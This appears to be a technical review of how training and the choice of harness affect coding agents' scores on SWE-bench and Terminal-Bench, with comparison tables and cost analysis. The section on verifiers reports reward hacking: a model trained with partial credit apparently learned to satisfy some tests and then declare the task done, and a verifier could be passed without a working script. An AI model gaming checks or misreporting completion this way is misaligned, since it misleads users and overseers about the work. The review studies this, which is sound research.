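| Pi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.0% | 20.2% | – |
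| Pi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 27.4% | – |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 49.5% | – |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Average of four terminal benchmarks | 5.7% | 12.5% | 19.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% | – | 29.6% |

Ivison and colleagues skipped imitation for Qwen3.5-9B because it did not help in early tests and lowered the model's score on one benchmark by as much as 10 points. The teacher models that produced the available trajectories were probably too weak for a newer model. Shen and colleagues' result is for a context window of 32,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the same trained model scored 54.2%.

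### What training can tie to a harness or a verifier

Both methods change *π*_θ(*R*ₜ | *I*ₜ), the probability of a response given the record. The record includes the harness's system prompt, tool definitions and layout of command output, and the response has to follow the harness's format. Training in one harness improves the model's responses to that harness's records. The skills may carry over to other records, but the training doesn't directly require this.

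Much of a trajectory can come from the harness. Yao and colleagues converted a public collection of Terminus 2 trajectories so they could train in a simpler harness that accepts one shell command per turn. The conversion changed almost every message, though the work in the trajectories stayed the same. They replaced the system prompt, joined each batch of commands into one line, and turned Terminus's analysis and plan fields into free-form reasoning. They also stripped the shell prompt and the echo of typed commands from the output, and replaced Terminus's request to confirm completion with a single "done" action.

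Tool-call syntax is the habit most closely tied to a harness. Shen and colleagues trained their model on the tool formats of SWE-agent, a research harness, and wrote a translation layer so that it could run in Claude Code. When details such as whitespace or the layout of directory listings differed from training, the model could get stuck in loops, for instance repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly. They report that performance drops significantly in such cases but give no figure.

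It is less clear whether a planning habit learned in Terminus 2 transfers to other harnesses. Terminus 2 requires an analysis and a plan in every reply. A model trained in it may learn to plan whenever a task is hard, or only to fill in those fields when the prompt asks for them. The two habits would look different only in a harness without those fields.

The harness and the verifier both affect when a model stops working on a task. The harness sets the signal for completion and the limit on steps. Yao and colleagues allowed 16 turns per attempt during reinforcement learning but 64 during testing, so their model was trained to finish early. The verifier determines which work is rewarded. A model usually can't see the tests, but over many attempts it can learn how much work they tend to require. It gets no reward for documentation, cleaning up or warning about remaining doubts if no test checks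 for them.

The same applies to how an agent reaches a result. In one synthetic task, the agent is told to write a script that reads several configuration files and generates a report. The verifier checks the report for certain lines but never runs the script, so an agent that writes the report directly gets the same reward as one that writes a working script.

Partial credit can make the problem worse. Yao and colleagues tried a reward that was half based on the share of tests passed and half a bonus for passing all of them, so an attempt that passed eight of ten tests earned 0.4. The model's reward rose during training, but its outputs became shorter and its scores on outside benchmarks fell. It had apparently learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task complete. Faulty verifiers in that collection probably contributed to this. When the researchers started from a model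 trained by imitation on a wider range of tasks, reinforcement learning improved the benchmark scores under both kinds of reward.

Some habits should be useful in any harness, such as giving up on a command that keeps failing or checking work before finishing. Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches these habits, while imitation teaches particular commands. In their trajectories, 12 measures of behaviour predicted success moderately well, ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for a list of the skills used.

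These are correlations. When the researchers gave the model an extra reward for checking its work, it checked more often but scored no higher. Penalising it for repeating near-identical commands did raise its average score. Finding a good habit in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the habit caused the gain.

### How developers make training tasks

Human-written tasks are too scarce and expensive for training at this scale, so developers have models write most training tasks. Pi and colleagues put existing maths, programming and software repair problems into the Terminus 2 prompt, without tests. They also had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 write new tasks, either from existing problems or by combining three to five basic skills, such as graph search and file parsing. The new tasks had tests but no worked solutions, and they shared nine ready-made container images, so the researchers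 didn't have to build and debug one for each task. DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted the tasks in Terminus 2 to produce the trajectories.

Qwen3-8B scored 7.0% after training on only the repair problems, 9.7% after training on all the adapted problems, and 12.4% after training on only the tasks built from basic skills.

Shen and colleagues found a way to make repair tasks without tests. They pick a random function in a project and tell the teacher, vaguely, that it has a certain type of bug. The teacher changes the code, then writes a description of the change in the style of a sample problem from SWE-bench Verified. In a second attempt it sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of changed lines in the two attempts, the score is

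*r* = |*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂| / |*P*₁|,

the share of the original change that the second attempt recovered. Because the method needs no tests, it works on any codebase, including a company's private one. The researchers put the cost of data and training at about $2,000 to surpass earlier fully open models.

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, and models often write bad ones. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their 14,601 generated tasks. It judged that 76% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 11% gave away the answer. Training on the repaired tasks produced a score of 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 27.3% for training on the unrepaired ones, a difference not much larger than the margins of error. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, where the scores were 65.6% and 59.8%. The estimated share of weak tests depends on the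 judge. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review an earlier version of the same collection, and it found weak tests in only 40% of tasks.

DeepSeek has the most elaborate process of these developers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's coding tasks come from public GitHub projects and from work sessions of its employees and partners. It keeps sessions that were very complex or in which the model did badly. Several agents then build each task:

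1. One agent checks that the project runs in a container and that a program can verify work on it. It chooses a starting point and decides what the tests should check, with the same fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass division as SWE-bench.
2. Another sets up the container, writes the tests and the instruction, and removes traces of the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads the attempts and looks for errors, shortcuts and mismatches between the instruction and the tests.
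5. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them, adjusts the difficulty and sends the task back for checking.

DeepSeek trains on these tasks in several harnesses, and it reviews tasks again as new attempts come in.

### Benchmark tasks, similar tasks and broader work

A developer can train on the benchmark's own tasks, on new tasks in the same format, or on a broader range of work. Developers try to keep the benchmark's own tasks out of the training data. Pi and colleagues removed every training prompt that shared 14 consecutive tokens with a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. Ivison and colleagues ran a similar check for 13-token matches and found none. Such checks catch copied text but can miss paraphrased tasks.

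Most of the published training uses tasks that resemble the benchmark's, sometimes closely. NVIDIA's tasks have the same directory layout as Terminal-Bench, the trajectories come from the same harness, and eight of the nine domains share their names with benchmark categories. This isn't cheating, but the model also practises the format of the test.

Training can also target the projects in a benchmark without using its tasks. Shen and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 trajectories from Django, which supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, compared with 45.6% for a model trained on 10,000 trajectories from other projects. If the rest of the score stayed the same, that difference would add three points to the total. The researchers did not use the benchmark's issues, but they took snapshots of Django from the years the benchmark covers. The later snapshots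 would already contain the maintainers' fixes for earlier issues, so some of the repaired code may have appeared in training. A company that trains an agent for its own codebase wants this kind of specialisation.

DeepSeek's work sessions come closer to the full range of programming, but the first agent still rejects any project that won't run in a container or that a program can't verify. Work that depends on a reviewer's judgement or a client's changing wishes is hard to include, so broad training still favours work that benchmarks can score.

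### Why the gains are hard to attribute

These reports show that training raises benchmark scores, often by far more than scores vary between reruns. They give much weaker evidence about why. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and credits better tasks and data with "essentially all of the observed gains". The new model scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 82.7% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. But it also has a different architecture, almost twice as many parameters and new pre-training data, and it was already better at coding before agent training began. The untuned version scored 79.4% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, ten points above its predecessor's score.

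Ivison and colleagues better isolated the effect of the tasks by training a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each of 13 task collections, with the same algorithm and harness. The untrained model scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. After training, scores ranged from 15.9% to 29.6%, with the highest coming from their own collection. The choice of tasks therefore matters, although the top few collections scored too close together to rank. Because every model was trained and tested in the same harness, the comparison cannot show how much of any gain came from better programming and how much from better use of that harness.

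In NVIDIA's experiments, Qwen3-8B rose from 2.5% to 5.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training only on maths problems in the Terminus 2 format. Better maths probably doesn't explain the gain, because NVIDIA's final models, which trained on all the data, solved none of the benchmark's four maths tasks. Practice with the terminal loop and the reply format is a more plausible explanation, though the gain itself is uncertain because the margin of error is 1.7 points. The format cannot be the only obstacle for this model, because Ivison and colleagues measured 0.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark in a simpler harness.

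## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

The most direct way to measure what a harness contributes is to run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses. The 2024 SWE-agent paper compared a plain command line with commands designed for language models, including an editor that rejected edits with syntax errors. The models of the time fixed more SWE-bench issues with the designed commands.

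The strongest current models seem to depend far less on their tools. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, leaving Claude Opus 5 to edit files through the shell. It solved 36 and 37 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 when it had all the tools. With the editing tools but no shell, it solved 34. A set of 45 tasks is too small to detect a loss of a few percentage points, but these results make a large loss unlikely.

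Some studies that swap the whole harness and keep the same models report gaps of more than 20 points, while others find differences only slightly larger than those between reruns.

### Studies that report wide gaps

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks, once each. The harnesses' average scores ranged from 52.4 (OpenClaw) to 76.2 (NanoBot), a gap of 23.8 points. Each score is the degree to which the agent completed the task, multiplied by a rating of its working process that another model gave after reading the trajectory. A security violation reduces the score to zero. On completion alone, the gap was 21.6 points. Only 22 of the tasks were software engineering, and many of the rest were office work or data analysis.

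A later version of the benchmark has 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses. On its 274 general tasks, OpenClaw scored higher than NanoBot with nine of the ten models, reversing the earlier ranking. The tasks, models and harness versions had all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but the earlier ranking was evidently not a lasting property of the harnesses.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses on 350 issue-repair tasks in eight programming languages. In the first version of the study, which ran each harness-model pair once, scores for the five harnesses differed by up to 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and up to 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If five equally good harnesses each ran once on 350 tasks, a 13% flip rate would give each score a standard deviation of √(0.13/700) ≈ 1.4 points, and the best and worst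 would differ by about 3 points on average. A later version tested seven harnesses with three runs of each pair, and the gap was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points with the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Strong models can also score very differently depending on the harness. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows involving several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, but GLM-5.1's scores in four harnesses differed by at most 0.9 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Leaderboard entries come from different submitters and dates, so that comparison is less controlled than the others.

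### Harness swaps measured against reruns

Most of these studies ran each pairing of model and harness only once or twice and had no rerun for comparison. Liu and Han used reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source harness that, like Claude Code, has typed tools and automatic compaction. They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 tasks that would take a human engineer more than an hour and 447 others, of which they could score 445. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the larger set. Every harness had a limit of 300 steps and no internet access, and they left most other settings at the developers' defaults.

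The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved. Commas separate runs of the same configuration.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
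| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness outscored the others on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for each difference included zero.

The larger set allows firmer conclusions. These are the pass rates in per cent:

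| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

Comparing three pairs of harnesses on each of four models gives twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% interval lies between −5 and +5 points, which is evidence that the true difference is small rather than just undetected. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han tightened the ±5-point limit from an initial ±10 after seeing how small a difference the task set could detect.

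The paper also compared flip rates, the share of tasks whose result changed between pass and fail. On the hard set, a harness swap flipped a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun, while a change of model flipped 26%. Equal flip rates don't prove that harnesses are equally good. If a swap turned 8% of tasks from pass to fail and 5% from fail to pass, the flip rate would be 13%, but the score would drop by 3 percentage points.

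Two other checks are more informative. A harness that is better at certain tasks should win them again in a second run. With the two Qwen models, pairs of harnesses had different results on 12 tasks in both runs. The same harness won both times on five of those tasks, and the winner changed on the other seven, which is about what chance would produce. Liu and Han also compared which source files the agents had edited, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The average overlap was 0.80 between two reruns, 0.79 between two harnesses with the same model, and 0.74 between two models in the same harness.

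A single run on the larger set could still have led to a false conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second run the gap was 3.4 points, which was statistically significant on its own. Over both runs combined, it was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### The interaction of model and harness

On the larger set, OpenCode scored 9.2 points below mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.8-27B and 1.8 points above it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The effect of the harness depended on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, 11 points. Averaged across the two models, OpenCode scored 3.7 points lower, but that figure would be a poor prediction for either model.

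OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B probably comes partly from how it handles cut-off responses. The model sometimes reasoned until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens for a single response. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. On the larger set, 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit and 33 of them failed, nearly all without any change to the code. Claude Code had cut-off responses in 52 attempts, but only one ended there. When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either harness had reached a limit, OpenCode's deficit against the other two fell from 8 and 9 points to 3.4 and 4.6, so cut-offs may account for about half of it. In a direct test on 73 affected tasks, quadrupling the limit raised the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but this increase could be chance (p = 0.076).

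With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Luck has probably inflated this lead, because it is the largest of 21 differences and comes from only 45 tasks. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is better established because it comes from ten times as many tasks.

The effect of a model's settings can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off the written reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard set fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. It rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode, but both of these changes were well within the noise.

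In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions before collecting data, then tested statistically whether the effect of the harness depends on the model. GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks, such as web research and reading files, so it is only indirect evidence about coding. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that required the model to write a complete plan before using any tools. The test rejected the hypothesis that the choice of harness affected every model equally (p < 0.0001).

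Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap between its best and worst harness on the harder questions, 28 points, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. That figure excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the provider's software, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap also partly reflects a difference in tools, because the simple loop had a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Opus benefited about equally from the two harnesses with identical tools. Those two harnesses did produce different results for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its score with its best harness.

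### Terminal tasks and successive releases

Harness effects on terminal tasks look similar, though the samples are small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger collection from Alibaba. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two harnesses, while MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the result neither establishes a harness effect nor rules out a large one. All three harnesses also used nearly the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between harnesses.

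Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 with each of their three harnesses, and it solved 19, 20 and 20. They also detected no difference between harnesses with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two benchmarks outside programming. For spreadsheet editing, they could rule out a gap of more than 2 points.

Continued work on a harness does not necessarily raise its scores. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, with one fixed model. They ran each release twice on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The pass rate did not improve significantly across releases, and some early releases did better than their successors. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

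With two runs on 50 tasks and a 13% flip rate, the smallest detectable difference between two releases is about 10 points. A trend across 35 releases is easier to detect than a single difference, but a slow gain of a few points could still have gone undetected. The ten-minute limit per task may also have penalised releases that took more steps.

Releases with more new features tended to have higher pass rates, and declines most often followed changes to context management or to the code that communicates with the model. But the researchers examined 22 development factors across only 35 releases, so some of these correlations may be accidental.

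Liu and Han found a similar pattern when they tested an old release of Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a version from September 2025, one or two fewer than in the current version. The old version cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not switch on extended reasoning by default.

### Why the studies disagree

Random variation in single runs explains some of the published differences, especially gaps of a few points on 50 or 100 tasks, but the differences of 24 to 27 points in Claw-SWE-Bench persisted over repeated runs.

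The connection between a harness and the benchmark can matter more than anything inside the harness. SWE-bench grades a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines. Zheng and colleagues first connected OpenClaw through a minimal adapter, which required the model to write the patch as its final answer. With GLM 5.1, OpenClaw scored 19.1%. With a full adapter, the model edited the files and separate software produced the patch. The same model and harness then scored 73.4%. Many of the patches written by the model had failed on details such as a wrong line number or a missing final newline. The full adapter also improved the instructions and the workspace, so the patch format does not explain all of the 54-point gain.

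The five-harness comparison used full adapters throughout, so this fault did not cause the 27.4-point difference. But each harness needed its own adapter, and a tester who knows one harness well may connect it better than the rest. Limits can also be unequal. In Vats and Golev's study, two harnesses stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit.

Results also depend on which harnesses a study tests. In the later version of *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and only 25.9 in Goose. Goose gave the model a shell for reading text files but no separate reading tool. In 261 attempts the researchers inspected, the model tried 68 times to call a tool named `read` or `read_file`, which did not exist. Other models switched to the shell. Qwen3.8-27B also scored poorly in NanoBot, at 34.3, but its scores in the other five harnesses were within 7 points of one another. Liu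 and Han tested the same model in three well-established coding harnesses, so they would have missed failures of this kind.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Harness-Bench found weaker models more sensitive to the harness, which may be because they are less able to work around an awkward interface. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA and Claude Opus 4.8 on PolyWorkBench show that this does not always hold. A strong model can also appear insensitive to the harness because the tasks are too easy for it. Of the 391 tasks shared by Liu and Han's three harnesses, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 358 in all three and failed 15 in all three, so its results differed between harnesses on only 18.

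The evidence suggests that, among mature coding harnesses with working connections to the benchmark, switching harnesses usually changes the pass rate on repository repair by less than 5 points. The effect is much larger when a particular model and harness work poorly together, and one model's results are a poor guide to which harnesses will work poorly with another.

### What harnesses change in cost

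Costs vary more between harnesses than pass rates do, and the size of the cost gap also depends on the model. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3 to 4 times as much per hard task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

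Because every step sends the whole record again, the number of steps has a large effect. Suppose the system prompt and tool definitions take up *P* tokens, each step adds *g* tokens to the history, and the attempt lasts *T* steps. Without compaction, the total input is roughly

*TP* + *gT*²/2.

Claude Code's *P* is about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. Despite the gap in *P*, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code had almost equal measured costs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, at 1.02 and 0.98 yuan. Mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, with typical growth of 1,037 tokens per step, while Claude Code took 104 steps, with typical growth of 1,308. The formula then gives about 10.4 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.8 million for Claude Code. The costs were closer than the token counts partly because providers charge much less for text that the model has recently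 processed.

Spending more does not reliably improve results. In Zheng and colleagues' three-run comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a harness called ZeroClaw solved 76.1% of the 350 tasks for $99, while Hermes Agent solved 81.7% for $36 and GenericAgent solved 71.5% for $12.

Vats and Golev report a much larger difference: OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is doubtful because Goose's total with Qwen 3.6 Plus averages only about 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the system prompt and tool definitions take up in most harnesses, so Goose's count probably leaves out the history it resends at each turn. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. In the later version of *Harness-Bench*, Goose used less than half as many tokens as OpenCode when both ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly more when both ran GLM-5.3.

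### Models in their makers' harnesses

Companies usually recommend their own harness for their models. In July 2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard listed six models, each in both its maker's harness and Terminus 2. The Terminal-Bench team ran the evaluations.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 78.2 ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 80.4 ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
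| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 74.6 ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 ± 2.7 | 66.1 ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 ± 2.9 | 70.3 ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 ± 2.7 | 74.4 ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The leaderboard does not define its margins, but judging by their size, they are probably 95% intervals for rerun noise. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks and a 13% flip rate, that noise alone would give an interval of about ±2.4 points. Such intervals would not cover the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks.

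On that reading, the gap between two scores is larger than rerun noise if it exceeds the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For GPT-5.5 this threshold is √(2.2² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.3 points, so its lead in Codex CLI is probably real, as is Claude Opus 4.8's lead in Claude Code. The leads of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within the noise. If each margin is instead a single standard error, the thresholds roughly double, and only the result for Gemini 3 Pro remains significant. That model did worse in Google's own harness. It also scored higher than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2, an odd result that suggests something else affected one of the entries.

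A model could score higher in its maker's harness because it was trained there, because the harness was adjusted to its habits, because it reasons more there, or because the tools are better. Swapping the harness can't distinguish these explanations, since it yields only two scores for a finished model and all four explanations predict a higher score in the maker's harness.

The result is just as ambiguous when a model does no better in its developer's own harness. On Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 76.5% in DeepSeek's harness, 5 points lower than in Hermes Agent. DeepSeek trained this model in several harnesses, so it may do well elsewhere because its skills are general or because it practised with similar tools. For most closed models, outsiders do not know which harnesses the company used in training, and swapping harnesses cannot reveal this. To separate the two explanations,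 researchers need a model whose training harness is known and a copy of the same model from before that training.

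## Experiments that move a fine-tuned model to a different harness

This comparison is possible because several groups have released fine-tuned coding models and described the harness each was trained in, and the base models are also public. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four of these models and their two base models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. Its software, also called DCAS, translates messages in both directions between a harness and a model. The harness runs unmodified, so even Claude Code can work with a model that Anthropic did not make.

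### Four fine-tuned models in four harnesses

The table gives pass rates in per cent, with at most 100 turns per attempt. Asterisks mark scores that the researchers quoted from other reports.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 29.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 52.6* |
| SERA-32B | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 54.2* |
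| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 50.5* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (base) | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 25.2* |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 49.7* |

The cloud company Nebius trained its model on trajectories from OpenHands, the open-source harness behind most public training data of this kind. The model's pass rate is 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-Lego model was also trained on OpenHands trajectories, about 18,000 of them (Tao, Chen and colleagues, *SWE-Lego*, 2026). It does much better than Nebius's model in mini-SWE-agent, but its performance drops sharply in OpenCode, where it solves fewer tasks than its base model.

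Shen and colleagues trained SERA-32B on SWE-agent trajectories. The DCAS table lists its 54.2% score under OpenHands, but this is probably a SWE-agent score. Shen and colleagues had warned that changing the tool format lowers the model's score, and its 33.4% in Claude Code suggests by how much. Nex-N1 had the most varied training. The Nex-AGI Team's *Nex-N1* (2025) describes more than 200 agent set-ups, generated largely by software, and seven tool-call formats.

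Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes scores to diverge between harnesses. The base models' scores do vary less in percentage points. The gap between the best and worst harness is 21 points for one base model and 14 for the other, compared with 28 to 44 points for the fine-tuned models.

### How much of each gain remains

A harness that is hard for the base model will probably be hard for the fine-tuned one too, so a lower score in a new harness does not by itself mean that the gain has gone. Retained gain allows for this. If *F* is the fine-tuned model's score and *B* the base model's, it is

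*R* = (*F*_new − *B*_new) / (*F*_train − *B*_train).

Fine-tuning raised the score of Nebius's model from 25.2 to 49.7 in OpenHands, a gain of 24.5 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the score rose from 14.0 to 20.4, a gain of 6.4 points, so about 26% of the gain carried over.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 78% ± 22 | 33% ± 18 | 26% ± 18 |
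| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 89% ± 24 | −42% ± 19 | 125% ± 28 |

The margins are approximate 95% intervals for rerun noise. They assume each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on this benchmark. Shen and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points across 78 experimental conditions with three runs each. Using their figure would make the intervals about a fifth narrower.

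Both models may have kept their whole gain in Claude Code. Nebius's model clearly lost most of its gain in the other two harnesses. SWE-Lego's gain in mini-SWE-agent was 125% of its gain in OpenHands, but this is weak evidence that it gained more in mini-SWE-agent, because the interval includes 100%.

The OpenHands scores add uncertainty that the margins don't include. All four fine-tuned scores come from other reports, which may have used more favourable settings. If they did, the retained gains are too low. For the base model, Qwen3-32B, Tao and colleagues report 23.2%, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured 29.0%. With the lower figure, SWE-Lego retains 71% of its gain in Claude Code, −34% in OpenCode and 101% in mini-SWE-agent.

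Shen and colleagues measured a gain of 25.1 points for SERA-32B with a 32,000-token window. The model retained about 41% of that gain in Claude Code, 69% in OpenCode and 73% in mini-SWE-agent, though the studies used different window sizes. Nex-N1 has no single training harness to use as the reference. It gained 27.6 points over the base model in Claude Code, 21.5 in OpenHands and just under 8 in each of the other harnesses.

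Eleven of the twelve scores in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are still above the base model's score in the same harness. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode. A customer who moved one of these models to another harness would therefore usually still benefit from the fine-tuning, but could not predict from the OpenHands score by how much.

The claim that base models are steady across harnesses also depends on measuring the drop in percentage points rather than as a share of the original score. Qwen3-32B falls from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72% of its score, while its three fine-tuned descendants lose between 29% and 69%. If Nex-N1's score fell by the same proportion as Qwen3-32B's, it would drop from 50.5% to about 14% (50.5 × 8.0/29.0). It actually scored 15.6%, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain its low score in mini-SWE-agent.

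The same calculation predicts that Nebius's model would score 27.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 54% in OpenCode, but it scored 20.4% and 35.8%. By either method, a good part of what this model learned depended on the harness.

Shibaev and colleagues made a more drastic change by removing the harness. They asked models to write single methods for Django, both in SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps and with no harness. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0% in SWE-agent and 52.9% without it. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a version fine-tuned for SWE-agent, scored 24.5% in the harness but only 5.9% without it, so it had apparently lost some of the base model's ability to work without a harness. The 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned version showed no such loss, scoring 66.6% without a harness compared with 64.1% for its base model.

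### Tool formats, context limits and planning habits

SWE-Lego scored only 8.4% in OpenCode because it writes its tool calls in a form that OpenCode's parser cannot read, so most of its attempts contained no action that the harness could execute. The score is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability to repair code. A translation layer might recover much of the lost performance, as the full adapter did for OpenClaw on Claw-SWE-Bench, but Thangarajah and colleagues did not test one.

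Context limits caused another kind of failure. SERA-32B and Nex-N1 were trained with windows of 32,768 tokens, while Claude Code allows for responses of up to 32,000 tokens, which leaves almost no room for the conversation. Claude Code's long system prompt and tool definitions would also have filled a large part of the original window. Requests failed until the researchers extended the models' windows with a standard technique called YaRN. The table shows scores after this extension, which may have lowered them because both models were working in a longer window than they were trained with.

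Neither obstacle explains why Nebius's model performs so much worse in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to planning, both explicit and implicit. Explicit planning means writing a plan before touching the code, as Claude Code's Plan Mode requires. Implicit planning is how an agent organises its work from turn to turn: how small the steps are, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and what it does after a failure. In their view, a model fine-tuned in OpenHands learns the style of planning used there and does badly in harnesses where that style doesn't fit.

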